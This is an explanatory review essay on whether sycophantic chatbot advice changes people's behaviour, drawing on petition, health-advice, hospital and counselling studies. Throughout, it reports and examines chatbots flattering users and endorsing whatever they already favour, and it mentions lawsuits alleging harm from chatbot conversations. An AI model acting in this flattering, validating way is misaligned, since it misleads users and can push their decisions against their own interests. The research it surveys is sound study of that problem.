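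AI did better than AppcoUK's fundraisers at raising money. In a separate experiment, it changed opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, on a 100-point scale. AI's advantage on both outcomes is compatible with the near-zero correlation in the petition experiments, which compared AI models with one another. Persuaders as different as an AI and a person may well differ on both opinion and action, even if small changes in an AI's instructions affect only one.

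### Paid attention, cheap actions and immediate measurement

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, and getting people's attention is harder outside a study. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) counts this among several bottlenecks that will limit AI's power to persuade, and thinks that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, also says it is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey experiment.

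According to AGI's *L’IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026), researchers at Cornell University examined 1.5 million Change.org petitions from before and after the site introduced an AI writing tool in 2023. Petitions became longer and used more complex words, but were no more likely to reach ten signatures. Isabel Corpus, the study's first author, explained that people usually come to a petition because someone they trust has shared it. The study doesn't contradict the experiments, because the tool helped campaigners write and did not talk to readers. Getting people's attention is less of a problem for personal advice, because people start those conversations themselves.

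The actions were also easy, and none required people to face an angry relative or give up a job. Signing took a minute or so, and participants in the Save the Children experiment could give at most £1, which they had just received.

Finally, the researchers recorded these actions straight after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated. In the experiments on opinions, the effect of AI shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A short-lived effect can still matter if it leads someone to sign a petition or send an angry message to a sister, because the signature and the message remain after the effect has faded.

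### What this suggests about agreeable advice

Like the petition's supporters, people who ask a chatbot for advice often already favour something they haven't yet done. Suppose the woman who cancelled the dinner has been thinking of writing to her whole family about how unfairly her sister has treated her, and a chatbot tells her that she has every right to be heard. Her opinion barely changes, because she thought so already, but she may write the message that evening. If agreeable advice works this way, experiments that measure only opinions will miss part of its influence on behaviour.

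The petition experiments make this possibility more plausible, but they didn't test it. Their chatbots urged people to take one particular action, whereas an agreeable chatbot may endorse what someone thinks without urging any action. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbots could not suggest an action unless the user raised it first. The woman was also originally leaning towards leaving things as they were, which requires no mobilising. Supporting a cause also differs from leaning towards an act, since many people who care about farm animals have never considered signing a petition.

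In one of the eight strategies, which comes fairly close to flattery, the model encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. This raised signing by between 16 and 21 points compared with a neutral conversation, so a flattering self-image evidently did not replace the act. But the model also asked for a signature, and the form appeared minutes later. If a chatbot praises a woman for deciding to ring her sister at the weekend, she may have days to start feeling that the decision was enough.

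To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers could recruit people who already support a petition and assign them to a chatbot that only agrees with them, one that also asks them to sign, or one that discusses something else. The number of signatures in the first group would show whether agreement can lead people to act without being asked.

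## What people do in the days and weeks after AI advice

In the petition experiments, the form appeared as soon as the conversation ended. The woman who cancelled her sister's birthday dinner would have to act later and without a prompt, and a researcher would have to contact her again to find out whether she did. Luettgau and colleagues carried out this kind of follow-up in July 2025 with a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults.

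Participants first chose an area of their lives (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a particular topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one of nine versions of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight versions discussed the participant's problem and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, whether they gave concrete or general advice, and whether they had the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The control group talked with the ninth version about hobbies. A separate AI model checked every reply and replaced any that seemed potentially harmful, so participants got slightly safer advice than ordinary users do.

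Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

### Three in four said they had followed the advice

| Group | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Everyone who discussed a personal problem | 75.6% |
| – chatbot had their personal details | 77.7% |
| – chatbot did not | 73.6% |
| Conversations about health | 73.0% |
| Conversations about relationships | 70.5% |
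| Conversations about careers | 64.8% |
| Problems of "very high" severity | 62% |
| Advice with "high" or "very high" stakes | Over 60% |
| Control group (hobbies) | 59.5% |

The rates for all three topics are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the topic rates and the overall rate must cover somewhat different people or conversations.

Severity is how serious the problem was, as judged by both the participant and GPT-4o. Stakes, which only GPT-4o judged, are how much the recommended step could change, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. The two were only weakly correlated (0.18), since a serious problem can call for a small step. For example, if a man's marriage is failing, a chatbot might advise him to start by writing down how he feels.

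People were most likely to follow advice about problems of moderate severity. The stakes made no significant difference, and Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on AI any less when more depends on it. But the evidence is thin for the highest stakes. Only seven people had "very high" stakes, too few for a reliable average, so the researchers left them out of their chart of these rates. The estimated effect of stakes was also slightly negative, and its range of plausible values only just included zero, so people may have been a little more careful when the stakes were higher.

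GPT-4o rated the stakes of the most prominent piece of advice in each conversation, but participants may have been thinking of a different piece when they said they had followed the advice. Suppose a chatbot suggests that the woman write down her thoughts, get an early night and ring her sister. If she does only the first two, she can still honestly say that she followed its advice.

The number of suggestions may also explain part of the gap between the advice groups and the control group, because the chatbots that discussed personal problems gave advice much more often than the one that discussed hobbies. If people had a 26% chance of following any one suggestion (an invented figure), about 59% would follow at least one of three suggestions, and about 78% would follow at least one of five. That difference is roughly the gap in the study, even though everyone in the example is equally willing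 to follow a given suggestion.

### Why this is not an effect of sycophancy

Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how agreeable the chatbot was, so their study cannot isolate the effect of sycophancy. They had GPT-4o score the chatbot's replies afterwards for five behaviours, including excessive agreement, flattery and "validation seeking" (trying to win the user's approval). They found no clear relationship between the overall score and whether people followed the advice. When they analysed each behaviour separately, they found that people reported following the advice more often after conversations with more flattery or validation seeking.

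Flattery may not have caused this. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he has just joined a gym and plans to go twice a week. The chatbot praises his commitment and recommends that he go twice a week, and he does. The conversation would count as flattering and the advice as followed, even though he would have gone anyway. The researchers similarly warn that a person's motivation could affect both how the chatbot talks to them and what they do later. They also decided on the separate analysis only after seeing their data, and examining five behaviours raised the chance of a misleading result.

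The hobby group's answers can't show how many people would have taken the recommended step unprompted. The researchers could have found out by asking everyone at the follow-up whether they had taken particular steps, such as seeing a doctor or applying for a job, and comparing the groups. This was possible because people in the hobby group had also chosen an area of their lives and answered the 16 questions before they talked about hobbies.

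Two results suggest that some participants weren't just carrying out existing plans. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, although surprising advice may also be easier to remember two weeks later. Giving the chatbot personal details also raised the share of participants who said they followed its advice by about four percentage points. The researchers decided at random whether the chatbot received those details, so the conversation probably changed either what people did or what they said they had done.

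People's stated intentions at the end of the first session strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice. This fits the earlier research on intentions, but people who told researchers they would follow the advice may not like to admit that they didn't, which could strengthen the link.

### No lasting gain in well-being

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had lower well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues think the hobby conversations temporarily improved people's well-being, so the early gap doesn't necessarily mean that talking about problems made anyone feel worse than before.

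The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. But both differences were about as large in the control group, which received advice on topics such as gardening or chess. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. Some people may also answer every question positively because they think the researchers expect them to.

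The well-being score combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life, so a benefit confined to one part of a person's life could be hard to detect. If the woman rang her sister and they made up, for example, most of her answers might hardly change.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues did vary how agreeable the chatbot was. Their three-week experiment divided 1,364 American participants into groups with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, each on a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

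From early on, the sycophantic group had a stronger intention to act on the advice than the neutral and challenging groups, and the difference did not grow. Of the ratings participants gave after each conversation, only the rating of how well they felt the chatbot understood them rose over the three weeks.

Whether they acted on the advice is much less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants what they had done because of it, but the main article reports only their intentions. The researchers had no independent record of what anyone did. If intentions predicted behaviour as they did in the British study, the sycophantic group would probably have reported following more advice, though some of that advice would have matched what they already intended to do.

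The sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they reported spending about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed how people saw their social lives but not how they behaved. But total time is a crude measure of behaviour, because the woman could spend as many hours with friends as before and still avoid her sister, or see her sister as often as before and never mention the dinner.

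The researchers attribute the drop in satisfaction to participants comparing other people with the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not vary the gap directly, so lower satisfaction could have narrowed the gap instead. For example, someone who has had a disappointing week with her friends may come to feel that the chatbot understands her nearly as well as they do.

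People who used the sycophantic chatbot also came closer to preferring it over friends and family as a source of advice. The gap between how inclined they were to ask each was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group. This could matter a good deal if it led people to stop consulting anyone who might disagree with them. But the article reports only whom people said they would ask, not whom they actually asked.

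The main article compares social satisfaction only between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so it doesn't show whether people with the challenging chatbot were more or less satisfied. The researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks, but people in the no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys. The 0.19-point difference could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction, that the neutral one raised it, or some of each. Emotional well-being did not differ among the three chatbot groups. People who had any chatbot did slightly better on it than people who had none, though that result was uncertain.

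### When the chatbot knows the person

Each conversation in the three-week study started afresh, whereas many commercial chatbots now keep information about their users between conversations. That information may help a chatbot flatter people more effectively, but it may also help it give them more practical advice. The British study found that people followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had their details, but Akbulut and colleagues found in *Tailored to you* that personalisation at first made people less willing to act on advice.

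In one study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. On the last day, for example, they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have. One version of the chatbot knew nothing about them, a second received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

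After the first session, ratings were 0.34 points lower with the memory version and 0.39 points lower with the profile version than with the version that had neither. Ratings then rose in all three groups, fastest in the profile group, whose gap had narrowed to about 0.2 points by the fifth day. The memory group's gap did not narrow significantly.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they are used to it. That can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may come from that version's instructions for tailoring its replies, which were the same as the profile version's.

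The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Participants in *Tailored to you* rated an intention minutes after the conversation, while the British participants reported weeks later on what they had done. The chatbots also had different information about the participants. The British chatbot knew how people had answered questions about the area they wanted to discuss, which could have made its advice more feasible. The profiles in the five-day study ranged from diet to politics, and much of that would be irrelevant to a quarrel.

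The five-day study also recorded how much people said about themselves. This increased over the days with the memory version, and faster than with the version that had no information about them. Yet people using the memory version did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. If people can miss a change in their behaviour during a conversation they have just had, their reports of what they did over the past two weeks deserve some caution.

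In another test, the researchers offered participants ten cents for each valid use of a paperclip they could list. An assistant supplied ideas on request, some of them physically impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the other participants did. This is slight evidence that familiarity doesn't make people accept anything an AI tells them, although the task didn't involve their feelings. The researchers did not vary sycophancy, and they suggest that future research study it in combination with personalisation.

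### What hospital records showed

Official records avoid the problems of memory and wishful reporting. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to study more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. For a month, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment and compared them with the same doctors' patients who received no offer.

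The advice was cautious rather than flattering. The chatbot attached a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 91% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a drug that harms a patient carries more legal risk than an unnecessary test.

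Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice.

| Outcome of the visit | Rate without the offer | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient received a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Patient had a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

The last column is larger because only 17% of the patients who received the offer used the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the users must account for the whole effect:

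effect of using = effect of offering ÷ share who used it = −4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ −27 points

As these figures illustrate, counting the people who followed advice can overstate its effect. Suppose that 87% of the chatbot's users, the average rate, would have received a prescription without it. After using it, about 60 of every 100 received one. The other 40 could all tell a researcher that they had taken the chatbot's advice and avoided medication. But 13 of them would not have received a prescription anyway, so the chatbot changed the outcome for only 27. The British study has no such baseline for its 75.6%.

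The effects occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' input, and were largely absent with doctors who stressed their own authority. This suggests that patients brought the advice to their appointments and that some doctors went along with it. Similarly, a chatbot may persuade the woman to ring her sister and apologise, but what happens next depends partly on her sister.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of preparing for the appointment. Patients who used the chatbot had to describe their symptoms in detail beforehand, and doctors found that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly, which might be why they prescribed less. Testing a chatbot that only helped patients describe their symptoms would show how much this mattered. Still, part of the fall in prescriptions was in antibiotics and traditional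 Chinese medicine, the treatments the chatbot warned about most.

In the months after the experiment, the same patients were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have diagnostic tests, but the effect on prescriptions had faded. Having the chatbot didn't noticeably change whether patients attended their appointments, bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests. In surveys, patients who had been offered it were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although some of these estimates were imprecise.

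The chatbot was not flattering anyone, so the experiment can't show what sycophantic advice does. It also doesn't show whether patients welcomed the advice. Some may have gone to the hospital hoping for antibiotics, while others may already have been wary of them and felt encouraged. To learn whether agreement made a difference, researchers would have needed to ask patients what they wanted before they opened the chatbot. The study does show that researchers can measure an effect of AI advice on recorded decisions without asking people what they did. They could do something similar with job applications or gym visits, but it would be harder with apologies, which people rarely record.

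### Lawsuits and other evidence from real use

The cases that have most alarmed the public are far more serious than anything in these experiments. Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile cases alleging that conversations with chatbots contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes or suicide. One lawsuit reported in 2024 claimed that the chatbot company Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide. Such a claim is one side's account until a court has tested it. Even a complete record of the conversations would show only what the chatbot and the user wrote, not what the user would have done without the chatbot. A lawsuit may also allege faults besides sycophancy, such as failing to notice a crisis or to direct someone to help.

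Logs of ordinary conversations cover many more people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. But a log normally ends when the user closes the chat. If the woman never mentions her sister again, the log will show that the chatbot endorsed her silence but not what she did afterward. If she does report back, she may not be typical, because people probably return more often when things have gone unusually badly or well.

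Users' accounts include more about what happened next but have a similar weakness. Suppose the woman writes online that a chatbot encouraged her to stay silent and that she and her sister are now estranged. She may be right that the advice was the cause, but the two might have drifted apart anyway. People who reconciled after the same advice also have little reason to write about it.

In the British trial, roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. Since the rates were so similar across the groups, the advice probably caused little or none of the decline. But at that rate, more than 100 of the people who had received personal advice got worse in the weeks afterwards. Each of them could truthfully have said that they got worse after talking to a chatbot about a problem, which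 people could easily mistake for evidence that the advice was the cause.

That finding doesn't rule out rare harm. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate that 800 million people were using ChatGPT at the time of their study. If its advice seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would be 8,000 people, but a trial with 2,302 participants would most likely include none of them. The trial also tested a single conversation with filtered replies, and its participants mostly had fairly minor problems, whereas some of the most worrying cases involve people already in distress who talked to a chatbot for a long time. Researchers can learn from lawsuits and personal accounts about harms that a trial of this size would miss, but not how common those harms are or how many of them sycophancy causes.

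## Whether candid advice is acted on more

In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry says that people sometimes need a friend to tell them they have done something wrong and should apologise. "We don't like that," she adds, but she thinks it is how people grow socially and morally. Her argument assumes that people take the friend's words seriously. If a chatbot tells the woman who cancelled her sister's birthday dinner that she owes an apology, she may decide that it hasn't understood the situation and carry on as before, or even become more stubborn.

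Some invented figures show how much depends on her reaction. Suppose that 20 of 100 women inclined to stay silent would ring their sisters without any advice. A candid chatbot advises all 100 to ring. Half of those who accept the advice ring, which is about the usual rate at which people act on good intentions. Those who reject it either behave as they would have anyway or become more determined to stay silent, which halves their chance of ringing.

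| Out of 100 women | No advice | 40 accept, the rest unaffected | 40 accept, the rest dig in | 20 accept, the rest dig in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice and ring | – | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ring without accepting any advice | 20 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Ring in total | 20 | 32 | 26 | 18 |

In the last column, candid advice leads to fewer phone calls than no advice. The example also assumes that, before the advice, the women who accept it were no more likely to call than the others. In practice they probably were, so the real gains would be smaller.

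### Feedback that makes performance worse

Honest feedback can do harm even when it isn't about anyone's character. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 results from studies in which researchers told people how well they were doing a task. Feedback improved performance by an average of d = 0.41, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. If the effects followed a bell curve, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than twice the average. Small studies produce some negative results by chance, but Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance could not explain so many.

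In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi write that they found no evidence that telling people they had failed had a different effect, on average, from telling them they had succeeded. This counts equally against the ideas that criticism is generally more useful than praise and that it generally puts people off. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the praise in such studies was presumably often deserved.

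The analysis drew on 131 studies with 12,652 participants, according to CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management. CEBMa's own review also found that the effects of feedback vary a great deal with the circumstances. Improving at a task also differs from apologising, because people usually want to perform well and need only to learn how, whereas the woman may understand the chatbot's advice and still not want to follow it.

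### Advice that feels like pressure

One reason people reject advice is reactance, the urge to resist when they feel someone is limiting their freedom to choose. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. "You must ring her tonight" might provoke it in a woman who was half planning to ring, while "I think you owe her an apology, but it's up to you" might not.

*Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of reactance to different styles of chatbot feedback, includes complaints from participants. One found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, and another felt that it wasn't doing what it was asked. Some people felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable without making them reflect. Others objected mainly to the tone, which they called "snarky" or "rude". One said, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was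 new." These remarks show why a person might dismiss a candid chatbot, but not how often that happens or whether it changes what people do afterwards.

It may also be harder for a chatbot than for a person to avoid seeming judgemental. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment by Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues. Nearly 2,000 people read a few messages between a therapist and a fictional client with depression. The messages were identical, but readers who believed a chatbot had written the therapist's part found them judgemental. Raimi's explanation is that sympathy from a chatbot, which has never been lonely or low, sounds insincere.

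But people can dislike an adviser and still take in what it tells them. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, yet became less certain of their own opinions after talking to them. Dislike of an adviser is therefore weak evidence that its advice has failed. Studies that followed people long enough to see how they behaved provide more useful evidence.

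### Two ways of counselling drinkers

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993), researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to a directive, confrontational counsellor, an empathetic, client-centred one, or a waiting list.

Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down a year later. People who had the check-up straight away cut down more than those who had to wait. Clients resisted the confrontational style more, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. However, the more a therapist confronted a client during the sessions, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65).

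That correlation is striking but hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues randomly assigned the counselling styles, but not how much confrontation each client received. A therapist probably argues more with a client who denies having a problem, and such a client might well drink more whatever the therapist does. Confrontation was also just one of the behaviours the researchers coded from audiotapes, and the strongest of several correlations tends to be an overestimate. Even ignoring that overestimate, there were so few clients that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

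The randomised comparison avoids these problems but is very imprecise. If the researchers split the 42 people evenly, each group had 14, and the difference between two groups would have had to be about one standard deviation for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Confrontation could therefore have been a good deal better or worse than empathy without the researchers detecting it. The empathetic counsellors were also trying to help people change, whereas a sycophantic counsellor would have told them that their drinking was fine.

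### Drawing out a person's own reasons

The empathetic approach developed into motivational interviewing, a short form of counselling for people who are unsure about changing. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* traces it to preparations for an earlier trial with problem drinkers, for which Miller trained nine counsellors in behavioural techniques and empathy. An unexpected finding drew his attention to how much a counsellor's manner can affect a client's behaviour.

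The counsellor tries to get clients to state their own reasons for changing. The counsellor might begin by telling the woman, "You were exhausted, and it hurt to be called selfish. You also sound as if you miss her. How would you like things to be between you by Christmas?" If she says she would like them to be speaking again, the counsellor can ask what it would take. She is unlikely to feel that this reason was forced on her, because she gave it herself.

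The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* rates motivational interviewing as having "strong research support" for drug and alcohol problems. It recommends the method particularly for clients who are reluctant, ambivalent or defensive, and describes a course of one to four sessions. The rating covers whether the treatment works, not how it compares with honest advice given politely and directly.

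Motivational interviewing is gentle but has a clear aim. A counsellor treating a drinker wants them to drink less or stop, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows whatever the user already favours. Motivational interviewing is also not quite the same as candid advice, since a counsellor can make much progress by asking questions without giving a verdict. If the woman asked outright whether she had behaved badly and the chatbot replied only with another question, it would be withholding the assessment that candid advice is supposed to provide. A chatbot could combine the two, for instance by starting with questions and then answering plainly.

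### Affirming the person before the bad news

Other psychologists have looked for ways to make people less defensive before they hear something unwelcome. They start from the idea that criticism of people's behaviour threatens their sense of being good and sensible. Thinking beforehand about what else they value in themselves, which psychologists call self-affirmation, may help people take the criticism more calmly.

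In the experiments Epton describes, half the participants do a self-affirming task, such as reflecting on a value that matters to them, and the other half do a task that isn't affirming. Both groups then read the same information about a health risk, and the researchers measure how far they accept it, what they intend to do and sometimes what they do. Harris and Epton (2009), in *The impact of self-affirmation on health cognition*, reviewed the early studies and found that self-affirmation could reduce resistance to such information. There was less evidence on behaviour at that stage, so Epton and Harris (2008), in *Self-affirmation promotes health behavior change*, tested whether self-affirmation changed what 93 women ate, and reported that it led them to eat more fruit and vegetables.

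*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (Epton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) later combined 144 experimental tests.

| Outcome | Tests | People | Average effect (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

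If half of a group would have changed their behaviour after reading the message, an effect of 0.32 would raise that share to about 63%, a useful gain from a few minutes' reflection. Behaviour also changed more than intention did, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

The reversal may not be real. The three rows come from different sets of tests, and those on behaviour were the smallest, averaging 59 people each, compared with 87 for intention. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 requires about 150 people per group, so most of these tests were far too small. Publication bias could therefore have inflated the average effect.

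Another meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), found that the size of a study's effect on intentions did not predict the size of its effect on behaviour. If self-affirmation helps people act, it may do so partly without changing what they say they will do, so an experiment that measures only intentions could miss the benefit. Harris and Epton (2010) found the early results encouraging but wrote that researchers still had to discover how self-affirmation works and what its limits are.

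### Why this doesn't vindicate sycophancy

The experiments affirmed the person but kept the criticism of their behaviour, so these results don't show that chatbots should praise people more. A smoker might reflect on being a loyal friend, for example, but she would still read that smoking causes cancer.

For the woman, the equivalent would be to spend a few minutes thinking about something she is proud of, perhaps how she looked after her father when he was ill, before the chatbot tells her that she owes her sister an apology. A sycophantic reply might leave her feeling just as good about herself, but by telling her that cancelling was fine. She would then have no bad news to accept, so being less defensive would serve no purpose.

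*Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) proposes that self-affirmation is more likely to change behaviour when a person feels psychologically threatened, has resources that help them change, and affirms themselves at the right time in relation to both. Sycophantic advice removes the feeling of threat. A candid chatbot can leave it in place and also help with resources, for example by working out with the woman how to begin the phone call.

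Compliments from a chatbot may not work like self-affirmation. In the self-affirmation experiments, participants did the reflecting themselves and had no reason to suspect flattery. Praising the woman as a devoted sister could even make ringing seem less necessary. Asking her what she values would be closer to what the researchers tested.

### Chatbots that disagree kindly

Few experiments have varied both candour and kindness. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not significantly change how much a single critical reply influenced people. But good listening involves more than a friendly tone. In a longer conversation, a chatbot can also ask questions about the user's position and show that it considers the position reasonable to hold.

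Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested a chatbot in two experiments with 1,035 people in total. People who heard counterarguments from the chatbot ended up with less extreme views than people who had chatted about something non-political. When the chatbot also accepted people's positions and asked questions, participants felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to them. They were also more aware that their own knowledge might be limited.

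If this carries over to private quarrels, the listening may matter as much as the argument. The woman could accept that she was wrong and still be too annoyed with her sister to ring, whereas feeling warmer towards her might be enough to make her do it. But Hruschka and Appel studied politics, and a stated willingness to talk to opponents is again an intention rather than an action.

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were less inclined to act on advice from a challenging chatbot than on advice from a sycophantic one. That is weak evidence against candour, because advice is easier to follow when it matches what people already want to do.

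### The case for validation

Validation may help even users who are in the wrong, because many people already know what they should do and are putting it off out of fear or shame. Another argument adds little for them, and criticism may make the shame worse. If the woman has decided to apologise but dreads her sister's anger, a chatbot may help her more by telling her that the dread is normal and that she can cope with the conversation than by going over her mistakes again.

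Some evidence supports this. Researchers at Stanford found that conversations with chatbots designed to improve well-being increased people's interest in seeing a human therapist, a step people tend to avoid. This was true even of people who had never had therapy or had been unwilling to try it. However, people who become interested may still not make an appointment. The chatbots also did more than validate users. One helps them see their life as a story, with challenges and strengths, and then identify what to do next. The researchers warn that their results do not extend to all emotional support from AI.

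Encouragement may also make generous people more generous, judging by the moral tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, although those participants hadn't been avoiding anything difficult.

Validation might also help by calming people down. PsyPost reports a study in which venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration more than writing in a journal did. A calmer woman might find it easier to ring her sister. But she might instead have rung to stop feeling so bad, and venting would then remove her reason to call. The study measured emotions, so it can't show which effect is more common.

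Couples are a closer parallel to the sisters. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* covers an experiment by Vowels and colleagues with 258 people having a conflict in their relationship. After one session with Amanda, a chatbot built on GPT-4o, people reported better communication and more satisfaction with their relationship, and they rated the chatbot highly on empathy. But a writing task did about as well, so much of the benefit may have come from setting out the problem, which people can do without anyone validating them.

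The main difficulty with the case for validation is that avoidance and action can both seem to deserve support. The woman is nervous about ringing and also tired of being the one who gives in. A chatbot could kindly encourage her to ring ("Of course you're nervous, and you can do this") or not to ring ("Of course you need some space"). Choosing between them requires judging whether she ought to ring. A chatbot that just follows a user's initial leaning will help people who were about to do the right thing, but it will equally encourage those who were looking for a reason not to.
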